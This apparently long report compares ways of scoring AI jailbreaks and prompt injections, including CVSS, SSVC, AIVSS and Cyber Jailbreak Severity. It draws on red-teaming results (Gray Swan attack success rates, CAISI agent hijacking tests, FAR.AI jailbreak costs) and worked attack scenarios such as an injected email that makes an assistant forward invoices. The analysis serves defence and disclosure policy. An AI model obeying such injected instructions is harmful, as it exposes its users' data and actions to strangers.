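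The clearest change is that more developers are now involved. Meserole (2026), executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic hadn't named Meta or OpenAI among its drafting partners. The members already have a use for a common scale, because they signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of what the agreement covers. With a shared scale, a company that receives a report could see how urgent the sender considers it.

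The Forum is less independent than the body Resilient Cyber had in mind, since Meserole describes it as industry-supported and all six members develop AI. But it reduces another risk the newsletter raises, that every developer could invent its own scale and security teams would have to translate between them.

Resilient Cyber also objects that CJS doesn't account for where a model runs. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. This difference matters most when an attacker hijacks someone else's AI system. CJS mainly covers people who use a model themselves to get help with attacks, and the danger then depends mostly on what the model can do. A company that deploys agents would still need something like AIVSS or the CVSS Environmental metrics.

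### Who applies it

Even a well-designed scale can give biased results if developers apply it to their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. They add that developers often grade reports against unpublished rubrics, and that a finding one company treats as top severity may barely interest another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that, even with this access, developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity.

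The Fable 5 case shows how such disputes can arise. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor because weaker models could do the same, and then published a draft scale on which that argument can bring a jailbreak down to the lowest level. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is reasonable, and Amazon helped draft the scale. Hellard, in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, reports that when Amazon's chief executive discussed the issue with US officials, his concerns were about powerful models in general rather than Anthropic specifically. But Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a low score, ran the published comparison with other models.

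Anthropic accepts that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect but argues that a common way to communicate approximate severity is valuable. That is a good argument for having a scale, but it leaves open who should do the scoring.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. A public rubric partly addresses their criticism, because outsiders who know about a jailbreak can score it themselves and compare results. Anthropic's reporting programme for hacking jailbreaks is open to anyone, requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks forbids researchers to disclose jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed them. Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks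 from their vulnerability disclosure programmes, so researchers cannot use those programmes to contest a rating.

Where developers still grade their own models, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to report the decision in published statistics. In the longer term, they want a third-party clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, to receive reports, score them against a common rubric and notify every affected developer at once. This would remove the conflict of interest in grading, but the clearinghouse would need access to many models to measure capability gain, and would have to repeat the measurement as those models changed.

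## Replacing the number with a decision tree

A company that learns of a flaw in its email assistant must decide whether to switch the assistant off today, restrict it this week or wait for the next update. A CVSS or AIVSS score does not specify which. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, have argued since 2018 that too many organisations treat Base scores as a measure of their own risk, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*.

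A year later, the group proposed an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019). An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw and follows the matching branches of a decision tree to an action. The system is "stakeholder-specific" because organisations with different jobs use different trees. A supplier decides whether to take engineers off other work to write a fix, while a customer decides when to install it.

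### The objection to CVSS arithmetic

The CVSS 3.1 formula gives Attack Complexity a weight of 0.77 if it is Low and 0.44 if it is High. Ranking a Low-complexity attack as easier is reasonable, but it is much harder to justify counting it for exactly 1.75 times as much, or multiplying that weight by three others. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021), the second version of SSVC, objects that FIRST never justified the formula formally or empirically.

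In a later study that Spring co-wrote, NIST, the US standards agency, compared scores from the version 3 formula with the judgement of the people who maintain CVSS. The two differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The formula reproduces expert opinion quite well, but this doesn't show that the opinion matches real harm. CVSS 4.0 answers part of the objection by starting from an expert ranking, but it still averages the differences between ranked scores to rate the milder vectors.

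The other complaint is that scores near a cut-off are unreliable. FIRST designed version 3 scores to be accurate to within half a point. Spring and colleagues calculate that, if the errors follow a bell curve, a score of 8.9 has a 60% chance of being High and a 40% chance of being Critical. An organisation that patches only Critical flaws at once would be acting on a distinction smaller than the score's margin of error. NIST found a smaller margin of 0.2 points, but 8.9 is still within that distance of the Critical cut-off at 9.0.

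SSVC avoids arithmetic by keeping both questions and answers in words. Its trees still depend on their designers' judgement, and Spring and colleagues call them hypotheses that need testing. But a critic can look up any combination of answers and dispute the action assigned to it.

### Decision points and actions

CISA (2022), the US cybersecurity agency, adapted SSVC for government bodies and critical infrastructure. Its tree uses five decision points.

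| Decision point | Possible answers | What the analyst decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | None, public proof of concept, active | Whether a way to exploit the flaw is public or attackers already use it |
| Automatable | No, yes | Whether attackers can reliably automate everything from finding targets to exploiting them |
| Technical Impact | Partial, total | How much control of the vulnerable component, or of its information, the attacker gains |
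| Mission Prevalence | Minimal, support, essential | How much organisations' essential work depends on the component |
| Public Well-Being Impact | Minimal, material, irreversible | Physical, environmental, financial and psychological harm to people |

The analyst combines the last two into a single answer. It is High if the component is essential or the harm irreversible, Low if both answers are Minimal, and Medium otherwise. That leaves 36 combinations, which lead to four actions:

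- **Track:** fix the flaw within the normal update schedule (18 combinations).
- **Track\*:** keep to the same schedule but watch the flaw more closely (4).
- **Attend:** involve supervisors and fix it sooner than normal (10).
- **Act:** involve the leadership and fix it as soon as possible (4).

Only flaws that attackers are already exploiting can reach Act.

SSVC's priorities can differ sharply from CVSS scores. In a pilot of the first version, Spring and colleagues compared SSVC outcomes with NVD's scores for nine flaws. One flaw that let an attacker make an insulin pump deliver a dose scored only 5.3, but SSVC put it ahead of the normal patch cycle. A flaw in finance software scored 8.8 but could wait for scheduled maintenance under SSVC, because nobody had published an exploit and the likely harm to people was minor.

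### A prompt injection that works one time in ten

Suppose an assistant can search a user's mailbox and send messages without approval. A stranger's email can make it forward invoices, but this works in only one attempt in ten. A researcher has published the text of the email, and nobody has reported an attack. Several public agencies use the assistant to support their essential work.

**Exploitation** is "public proof of concept", because a published text that works one time in ten still shows how to carry out the attack. CISA also accepts a well-known method of exploitation as a proof of concept, which arguably covers prompt injection in general. An analyst might therefore choose this answer even if the researcher had kept the text private.

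**Automatable** depends on four steps. An attacker can collect email addresses with a script, reuse the same text for every target and send it by ordinary email. The fourth step is exploitation, which has a low success rate. CISA accepts default defences that frustrate exploitation, such as memory randomisation, as a reason to answer No. But Spring and colleagues count only firm barriers and exclude "stochastic" ones, such as the chance that a user won't click on a link. A model's tendency to ignore nine malicious emails in ten is more like a stochastic barrier. A mailing to 10,000 such assistants would succeed about 1,000 times, so the answer is Yes.

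**Technical Impact** is the only decision point with an explicit rule about chance. The answer is Partial if the attacker has a low chance of total control and can't reasonably make enough attempts to overcome it. Here the attacker can trigger everything the assistant can do, which Spring and colleagues count as total control. If attempts are independent, 22 emails to the same mailbox give a 90% chance of at least one success, so the answer is Total unless a filter blocks the sender or the user notices the strange messages first.

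**Mission and well-being** is Medium because the assistant supports essential work and leaked invoices do little harm to the public. The success rate does not affect this rating.

These answers lead to Track\*. An injection that worked every time would get the same result. The next table shows what would change if the analyst judged the effect of the success rate differently.

| Automatable | Technical Impact | Public proof of concept | Active exploitation |
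|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Total | Track\* | Act |
| Yes | Partial | Track | Attend |
| No | Total | Track\* | Attend |
| No | Partial | Track | Track |

The choice can determine whether the fix is an emergency or a routine update once attackers start using the injection, but it hardly matters before then, because Track and Track\* have the same deadline.

The number of attempts an attacker can realistically make therefore matters more than the success rate. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker would need to send about 2,300 emails for a 90% chance of success against one mailbox, and somebody would probably notice that many. Technical Impact would then be Partial. But a criminal who sends one email to each of a million mailboxes would still compromise about a thousand of them. Neither version of the rule makes clear whether attempts against different victims count together. CISA, which looks after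 many organisations, has good reason to count them together, while a single company might consider only its own mailboxes.

SSVC has no "unknown" answer, so an analyst without a measured success rate has to make a reasonable assumption from past cases. Spring and colleagues recommend checking the state of exploitation every day but never rechecking Technical Impact, which they expect to stay the same for a given flaw. That advice suits ordinary software, but an update to a hosted model can change the success rate enough to change the Technical Impact answer.

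SSVC treats restricting the assistant as a response, like patching, and the organisation can answer the questions again after either one. The new answers may not reflect the full benefit. If the company stops the assistant from sending mail, an attacker might still control everything the assistant can still do, and Technical Impact would stay at Total.

### The draft tree for agents

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* applied SSVC and other systems to 56 attacks, but CISA's tree has no questions about what an AI agent can do. OWASP's AIVSS project is working on a tree that does. Householder (2025), one of SSVC's creators, posted the first version, *AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, in November 2025.

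The draft is unfinished, and CERT/CC's *AIVSS* still has a placeholder where the introduction should be. Its tree has three decision points:

- The state of exploitation, with the same three answers as CISA's.
- The agent's impact level: a closely supervised "copilot", a "specialist" with autonomy in one field, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems.
- The importance of the systems and data that the agent can affect: contained, significant or critical.

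The 27 combinations lead to four outcomes: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. If the email assistant is a specialist that can affect only one user's data, the published injection gets "scheduled", whatever its success rate. If attackers start using it, the outcome becomes "out-of-cycle".

This tree assigns urgent responses much more readily than CISA's. Of its 27 combinations, only one leads to "defer" and seven to "scheduled", so the other 19 call for faster action than normal maintenance. In CISA's tree, half of the combinations end in Track.

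The draft also does little to distinguish flaws in the same agent. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* says an organisation should assess the impact level for the whole system, not for each vulnerability. The third decision point also describes what the agent can affect, so two flaws in one agent would differ only in their state of exploitation, even if one exposed a single calendar entry and the other the whole mailbox.

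Nondeterminism enters the tree indirectly, through the impact level. This level combines twelve factors with three values each, which would need a table of 531,441 rows, so Householder split the factors across three smaller tables. In one of these, CERT/CC's *AIVSS Predictability and Influence*, more variable behaviour can make an agent count as "opaque" but never as more predictable. For some powerful agents, a change from bounded to high variance raises the impact level from specialist to prime mover, which can move a flaw with a public exploit from "scheduled" to "out-of-cycle". As in the AIVSS formula, variability can only increase the urgency, even when it makes the attack fail more often.

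OWASP wants the tree to turn AIVSS severity bands into decisions. The draft doesn't yet do this, because neither the AIVSS score nor the CVSS score is one of its inputs.

### Guidance for frontier AI companies

The CVE Program also recommends SSVC in *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which sets out a six-month trial in which frontier AI companies can publish CVE records for vulnerabilities they discover. The programme expects AI to find flaws faster than its existing processes can handle. It recommends that companies have a language model attempt an SSVC analysis "where practical", so that readers have more than a CVSS score when the number of records rises quickly. Organisations that publish CVE records don't commonly include SSVC data now.

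The guidance also recommends that companies record the conditions for an attack, including the configuration, the assumed exposure, any login requirements and what the deployment depends on. This would suit prompt injection well, although the guidance is mainly about flaws that AI finds, not attacks on AI. For an email assistant, a company could state which tools the assistant has and whether strangers' messages reach it. The CVE Program doesn't mention success rates, but a company could put the rate and test conditions in the same part of the record.

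The company that finds a flaw can judge whether an attack is automatable and how much control it gives the attacker, but it usually can't know how much each customer depends on the product. Customers reading a published analysis would still have to judge that themselves.

### Few outcomes and no ranking

The main weakness of a decision tree is that it gives many flaws the same outcome. A security team with 300 findings marked Track has no indication of where to start.

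Spring and colleagues reply that flaws with the same outcome are equally urgent, so a team can fix them in whatever order is convenient. They argue that CVSS only appears to offer a finer ranking. Citing earlier research, they put scoring errors in practice at about 1.5 to 2.5 points. An error of 1.5 points on either side of 5.5 covers the whole Medium band, from 4.0 to 6.9.

This is a good reason to ignore the difference between 4.5 and 4.6. But a flaw scored 6.9 is still more likely to be severe than one scored 4.0, so they go too far in suggesting that the whole order is random. SSVC outcomes also vary between analysts. In a pilot with six people, five of them SSVC's own authors, agreement on the final outcome was only 0.23 for suppliers and 0.30 for customers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Spring and colleagues revised the questions afterwards but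 didn't repeat the test.

Assessors can rank findings without arithmetic. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a tool based on a related method, sorts them first by whether an assessor has confirmed an AI risk factor and then by CVSS severity band. This ranks every finding, but it puts a Medium flaw linked to a confirmed factor ahead of a Critical flaw linked to a factor that nobody has assessed.

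CERT/CC also lets teams change the tree by choosing their own decision points and attaching different actions to the same answers, depending on how much risk they accept. A company that handles many prompt injections could add a question asking whether an attacker needs a few attempts, many attempts or more than anyone could make. The three answers would expand CISA's table from 36 rows to 108. The new question would separate reliable attacks from unreliable ones, but the company could no longer compare its outcomes directly with those of organisations that use the standard tree.

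## Should an attack that works only sometimes score lower?

The scoring methods disagree even about the direction in which unreliability counts.

| Effect on severity | Where it applies | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | Promptfoo's formula, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), and CVSS when an analyst uses Attack Complexity or Attack Requirements to record unreliability | The attacker often fails |
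| Leaves it unchanged | CVSS as FIRST defines it, and SSVC when the attacker can retry enough | The attacker keeps trying until the attack works |
| Raises it | AIVSS and CERT/CC's draft tree for agents | Unpredictable behaviour is harder to reproduce and rule out |

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that retrying helps attackers a lot, but often much less than the simple formula for repeated attempts predicts.

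### What attackers gain by retrying

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and described the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). The agent was given an ordinary task, but the data it read contained an attacker's instructions. The attacker had five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt at each attack to 80% after 25.

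Newer models resist single attempts far better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 prompt injections that had worked well across different models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
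| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

An attacker who gets 15 attempts instead of one is roughly ten times as likely to succeed against each model, so a single-attempt rate badly understates the threat from anyone who can retry. But assuming the attack will succeed would overstate the threat, since 15 attempts still fail against Fable 5.1 in 99% of cases. Other developers' models did worse. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best of these models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of them.

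### Why an average misleads

An attack with an average success rate of 2% may work occasionally on every target, or it may work every time on a few targets and never on the rest. Retrying helps the attacker only in the first case.

Anthropic's system card reports tests that can help show which case is closer to reality. They used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts in each scenario. The next table compares the number of scenarios in which Shade succeeded at least once with the number expected if all scenarios were equally vulnerable and all attempts were independent. The models used extended thinking and had no special protection against prompt injection.

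| Test and model | Success per attempt | Expected scenarios | Actual scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 of 40 | 27 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 of 40 | 7 |
| Computer use, Fable 5 | 2.50% | 14 of 14 | 6 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.18% | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| Computer use, Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 |

In every row but the last, which rests on only two successes, the attacker broke far fewer scenarios than the average rate implies. Opus 5 is the clearest case. The average success rate was 0.18%, but all five successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts came in a single scenario, where the rate was 2.5%. At that rate, 100 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

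A CVE record usually concerns one attack on one product, so an analyst needs the success rate for that combination, not the model's average. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons have an average success rate of 1.4% in one attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. Given that average, the chance that an attack on GPT-6.2 Astra works at least once in 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1.4%, if each attack either always works or never does, to 76%, if all attacks are equally likely to work.

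Success rates also vary between attackers, which an average doesn't show. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, managed at least one break. Participants sent over 1,200 messages each on average. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of working, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Some people may have given up after a few tries, but skill probably explains much of the gap.

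An average success rate over different goals can also mix minor harms with serious ones. In CAISI's tests, the elaborate theft of a user's files rarely succeeded, while running a malicious script often did. CAISI warned against dismissing the theft because of its low success rate. A scoring method that subtracts points for unreliability may subtract the most from attacks with many steps, which can also be the most harmful.

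### One try, or a few before detection

The argument that attackers can retry doesn't hold when a failed attempt exposes them. Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers risk detection with each attempt and usually can't practise on the exact target.

A small model shows how much detection matters. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure has a probability d of alerting someone who then stops the attacker. Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on gives an overall chance of

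p / (p + d(1 − p))

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Attack with a 2% success rate | Attack with a 20% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% | 96% |
| 10% | 17% | 71% |
| 50% | 4% | 33% |
| 100% (one try only) | 2% | 20% |

The success rate matters more when the attacker has fewer chances to try. It hardly matters when someone jailbreaks a chatbot from disposable accounts, because they can keep trying until the attack works. If someone plants instructions in a document that one company's assistant will read only once, the success rate is the chance that the attack works at all.

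The answer also depends on whose risk the score describes. An attacker who sends the same malicious email to many inboxes will find some victims even at a low success rate. A vendor that publishes one score for all its customers therefore has good reason to ignore the low rate. A single customer faces a smaller risk and could reflect that in its own assessment.

Reliability also matters when an attacker needs a long series of answers. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, distinguishes jailbreaks that support a harmful process over many interactions from one-off failures in which a model says something toxic. If a project needs 20 correct answers and each request works 90% of the time, the chance of getting all 20 without a retry is only 12%. An attacker who can tell good answers from bad ones can retry, and would need about 22 requests on average, or about 1,000 if each request works only 2%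 of the time. If the attacker can't tell, errors accumulate and a low success rate is a real obstacle.

### How much the rate changes

A success rate depends heavily on the test conditions, which makes it hard to build into a score that should stay constant.

A higher temperature raises the success rate of an attack that usually fails and lowers that of one that usually works, because more randomness brings the chances of refusal and compliance closer together. For example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 might lower a success rate from 98.2% to 88.1%.

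**Settings and system prompts** also matter. Turning off extended thinking raised Shade's success rate against Opus 5 in computer use from 0.18% to 3.57%. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Developers who access a model through its API write their own system prompts, and an attacker with that access can use the system prompt as part of a jailbreak.

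Tools can turn a robust model into a vulnerable one. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

**Attacker effort** has the largest effect. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, using tasks on which they hadn't developed the attacks. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of Shade, with equally dramatic results in the coding tests:

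| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier version of the attacker, but much less safe against the stronger new version. A severity score that used either set of rates would depend on which attacker the tester had. Cisco found a similar problem with longer conversations. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 succeeded at nearly equal rates with single messages (2.19% and 2.74%), but at 11.16% and 24.68% when the attacker could continue the conversation.

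The model that answers a request may not be the one it was sent to. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request as possibly dangerous cyber activity, they pass it to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding tests with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifiers may have left Fable 5.1 the attacks that were easier to resist, but a vulnerability record that named only Fable 5.1 would still misidentify the source of the weakness.

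Model updates can quickly make a published attack success rate obsolete. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Changes to the test can also affect the rate. The Decoder gave Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September system card gave 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks and Anthropic had changed the test setup.

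Some results do carry over between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models and broke each one at least once. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An analyst who knows that an attack beats a robust model therefore has some reason to worry about weaker ones, even without a measured success rate for them.

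### What a small test can show

An attack that fails 50 times out of 50 may still work fairly often. To find the highest success rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, solve

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

If an attack fails 50 times in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 5.8%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After 1,000 failures in a row, the limit falls to 0.3%. When every attempt has failed, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

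Rates above zero are uncertain too. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard formula that works well for small samples.

| Measured rate | After 50 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 10% | 4.3% to 21.4% | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 50% | 36.6% to 63.4% | 46.9% to 53.1% |

These figures assume independent attempts under the same conditions. Repeating an attack in one scenario reveals little about others. Anthropic's 2,800 computer-use attempts covered only 14 scenarios, and Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in one of them. If those 14 were a random sample of real uses, that result would be compatible with anywhere from 1% to 31% of uses being vulnerable.

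Mistakes in judging whether an attack worked also distort the measured success rate, especially when the true rate is low. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, used automated evaluators to identify successful jailbreaks. In a random check of 100 replies from GPT-5.5, human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks, but the evaluators had flagged two. A test that relied on such evaluators could report a 2% success rate even if no attack had worked.

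### When defenders can't reproduce an attack

The argument for scoring unreliable attacks higher is that defenders have more trouble reproducing them and confirming that they are fixed. If an attack works 2% of the time, a vendor needs 149 failed attempts in a row after a supposed fix to be 95% confident that the old rate no longer applies. At 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial fix that lowers the rate from 2% to 1%, the vendor would have to make about 2,300 attempts on each version. A vendor that makes too few attempts may reject a valid report or announce a fix that doesn't work, which leaves customers exposed for longer.

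Failure to reproduce an attack is a good reason to test more and to be cautious about closing the report, but a weak reason to raise the severity score. It makes the assessment less certain without making the attack more harmful, and a higher score would hide that uncertainty. Raising the score would also favour false reports, because they are the hardest to reproduce.

An attack with a low average success rate can still deserve a higher score than that average suggests if it works every time on a small group of targets. If the attack always succeeds against a configuration that 2% of a product's customers use, those customers face the same risk as from any reliable exploit. FIRST's rule of assuming the vulnerable configuration covers this case well. AIVSS doesn't, because its Non-determinism factor describes how variable the agent is, not which targets the attack works on.

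### Cost to break

Measuring an attacker's effort avoids some of the problems with success rates. *Risk Under Pressure* argues in its abstract that a success rate at a fixed number of queries treats all attacks as equally demanding, though the computation they require can differ by orders of magnitude. It proposes measuring the total computation instead.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI measured cost in dollars. They combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and had an experienced tester design another 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. To save money, they first screened each attack on smaller sets of requests.

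| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The 75% threshold excludes lucky one-off successes and reduces the effect of occasional evaluator errors. The models' ranking is also stable under different assumptions about the attacker.

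The dollar amounts are much less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24 for hacking-related requests to Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues also estimate $206 for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply before testing them fully, and $954 for one who skips the screening. All these estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

The $14,000 limit needs particular care because it rises with the number of attacks tested. It comes from the same reasoning as the 5.8% limit for 50 failures. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many attacks without success, the limit would have roughly doubled, although the models would have been no safer. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which can be more effective against strong models.

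The bigger limitation for vulnerability scoring is that FAR.AI put a price on finding a jailbreak, which describes a model's safeguards as a whole. Once someone posts a working jailbreak online, other attackers can skip the search. The relevant cost is then the cost per success, which is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. At 10 cents an attempt, a jailbreak that works 2% of the time costs $5 per success, compared with 10 cents for one that always works. That difference would deter few serious criminals, so a low success rate is a poor reason to lower the score when attackers can retry safely.

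### What would settle the question

Developers don't yet publish comparable figures. VentureBeat compared their safety documents for models from spring 2026. Anthropic reported prompt injection tests in four kinds of environment and showed how success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for one kind, and Google published no such test for Gemini. A common reporting standard would need to include:

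- results for each scenario after one attempt and after many, with the number of attempts and confidence intervals
- the date, the model that actually answered, its settings, system prompt and tools, and any safeguards
- the attacker's budget, skill and knowledge of the target, and whether failed attempts risked detection
- the error rate of whoever or whatever judged success

It should also include a control test without the attack, since a model may sometimes comply with a plain request. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, already measures how a system's behaviour differs with and without jailbreaks, using the same evaluators for both.

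Better test reports still wouldn't show how real attackers respond to unreliability. Researchers could study this by following disclosed attacks with similar potential damage but different success rates and counting the victims of each. The score should ignore the success rate if attacks that work 2% of the time harm about as many people as reliable ones, and should be lower if they harm far fewer. A higher score would make sense only if unreliable attacks did more harm, for example because they stayed unfixed for longer. Researchers can't use EchoLeak and SearchLeak for this comparison because neither attack's public record includes a success rate.

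## Harms outside confidentiality, integrity and availability

Scoring methods also differ in what they count as damage from a successful attack. CVSS covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and some AI attacks fit these categories much better than others. The table gives CVSS 4.0 Base scores for four attacks, with a narrow and a broad reading of each.

| Attack | Narrow reading | Score | Broad reading | Score |
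|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reveals other customers' orders | Low loss of confidentiality | 6.9 | High loss of confidentiality | 8.7 |
| A jailbroken model tells its user how to make a nerve agent | No loss | 0.0 | High loss of confidentiality or integrity | 8.7 |
| An assistant favours a company that tampered with its memory | Low loss of integrity | 5.3 | High loss of integrity | 7.1 |
| An assistant unlocks a front door for a stranger | The lock is a separate system | 7.7 | The lock is part of the assistant | 8.7 |

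In all four cases, the attacker works over the internet, needs no account, and doesn't have to evade a defence or wait for a special condition. The memory attack also needs the victim to click a button, which counts as Passive interaction in these scores.

The biggest step in CVSS is from no impact to a Low impact. With the other metrics at their most severe values, a vulnerability scores 0.0 if it has no impact and 6.9 if it has either one Low impact or three. An analyst who decides that a jailbreak causes even a slight loss of integrity therefore adds almost seven points to its score.

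### Data leaked through a tool

*Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026), an article for the bug bounty company Intigriti, describes a customer service chatbot that can look up orders. A prompt injection makes it fetch another customer's order and show the details to the attacker. Like EchoLeak, this is an ordinary loss of confidentiality.

Under FIRST's definitions, a confidentiality loss is Low if the attacker can't choose what they get or gets only a limited amount. It is High if they get everything, or something whose disclosure does direct, serious harm. An injection that returns one random order would be Low, while one that lets the attacker request any order by number would arguably be High.

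Analysts still have to agree on what is confidential. CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists 29 CVE records under *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The newest, from November 2026, describes a flaw that lets a logged-in user make the chat assistant in OpsTree's REMS software reveal its system prompt. The security company VulnCheck called this a Low loss of confidentiality and scored the flaw 5.3. Microsoft doesn't consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability.

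CVSS also works less well before anyone has demonstrated a leak. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examines skills, add-ons that give an agent new instructions and abilities. A language model picks the CVSS values, and the standard formula turns them into a score. The data exposure category scored only 1.84, presumably an average, since a single CVSS score has one decimal place. *SkillVetBench* attributes the low score to dangers that lie entirely in natural-language instructions. It is also likely low because analysts should count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, and it is hard to be confident about what a model will do with a suspicious instruction.

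### Dangerous instructions for the user who asked

An example from FIRST supports the narrow reading of the nerve agent case, which gives a score of 0.0. If a web server reveals its administrator's password, the analyst should count the disclosure but not what the attacker might do with the password later, unless the attacker is known to have somewhere to use it. What a user might later do with a nerve agent recipe is even further removed from the vulnerability.

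An analyst who wants a higher score could record a loss of confidentiality or of integrity. Confidentiality means limiting disclosure to authorised users, and the developer has not authorised this user to receive the recipe. The definition of a High integrity loss includes "a complete loss of protection", which could describe a model whose safety training has failed. Rating either loss High gives a score of 8.7.

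Neither confidentiality nor integrity fits the recipe well. The recipe may come from public text in the model's training data, so it is hardly restricted information that the system manages. In the definition of integrity impact, "protection" refers to files and data. Scoring the jailbreak as an integrity loss would also give a rude poem the same score as the recipe, because the same training failed in both cases.

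The most consistent reading of FIRST's glossary is that CVSS doesn't apply to this jailbreak. The glossary defines a vulnerability as a flaw that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and this jailbreak harms none of them. The glossary also calls a system "affected" if a user or operator must act to deal with a vulnerability, and says that an affected system must not score 0.0. A developer who has to train a new classifier after the jailbreak is acting, but not to deal with a vulnerability as the glossary defines it. Publishing a 0.0 would still be misleading, because readers would take it to mean that the jailbreak is harmless. CJS avoids the problem by rating capability gain instead.

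### False or biased advice to someone else

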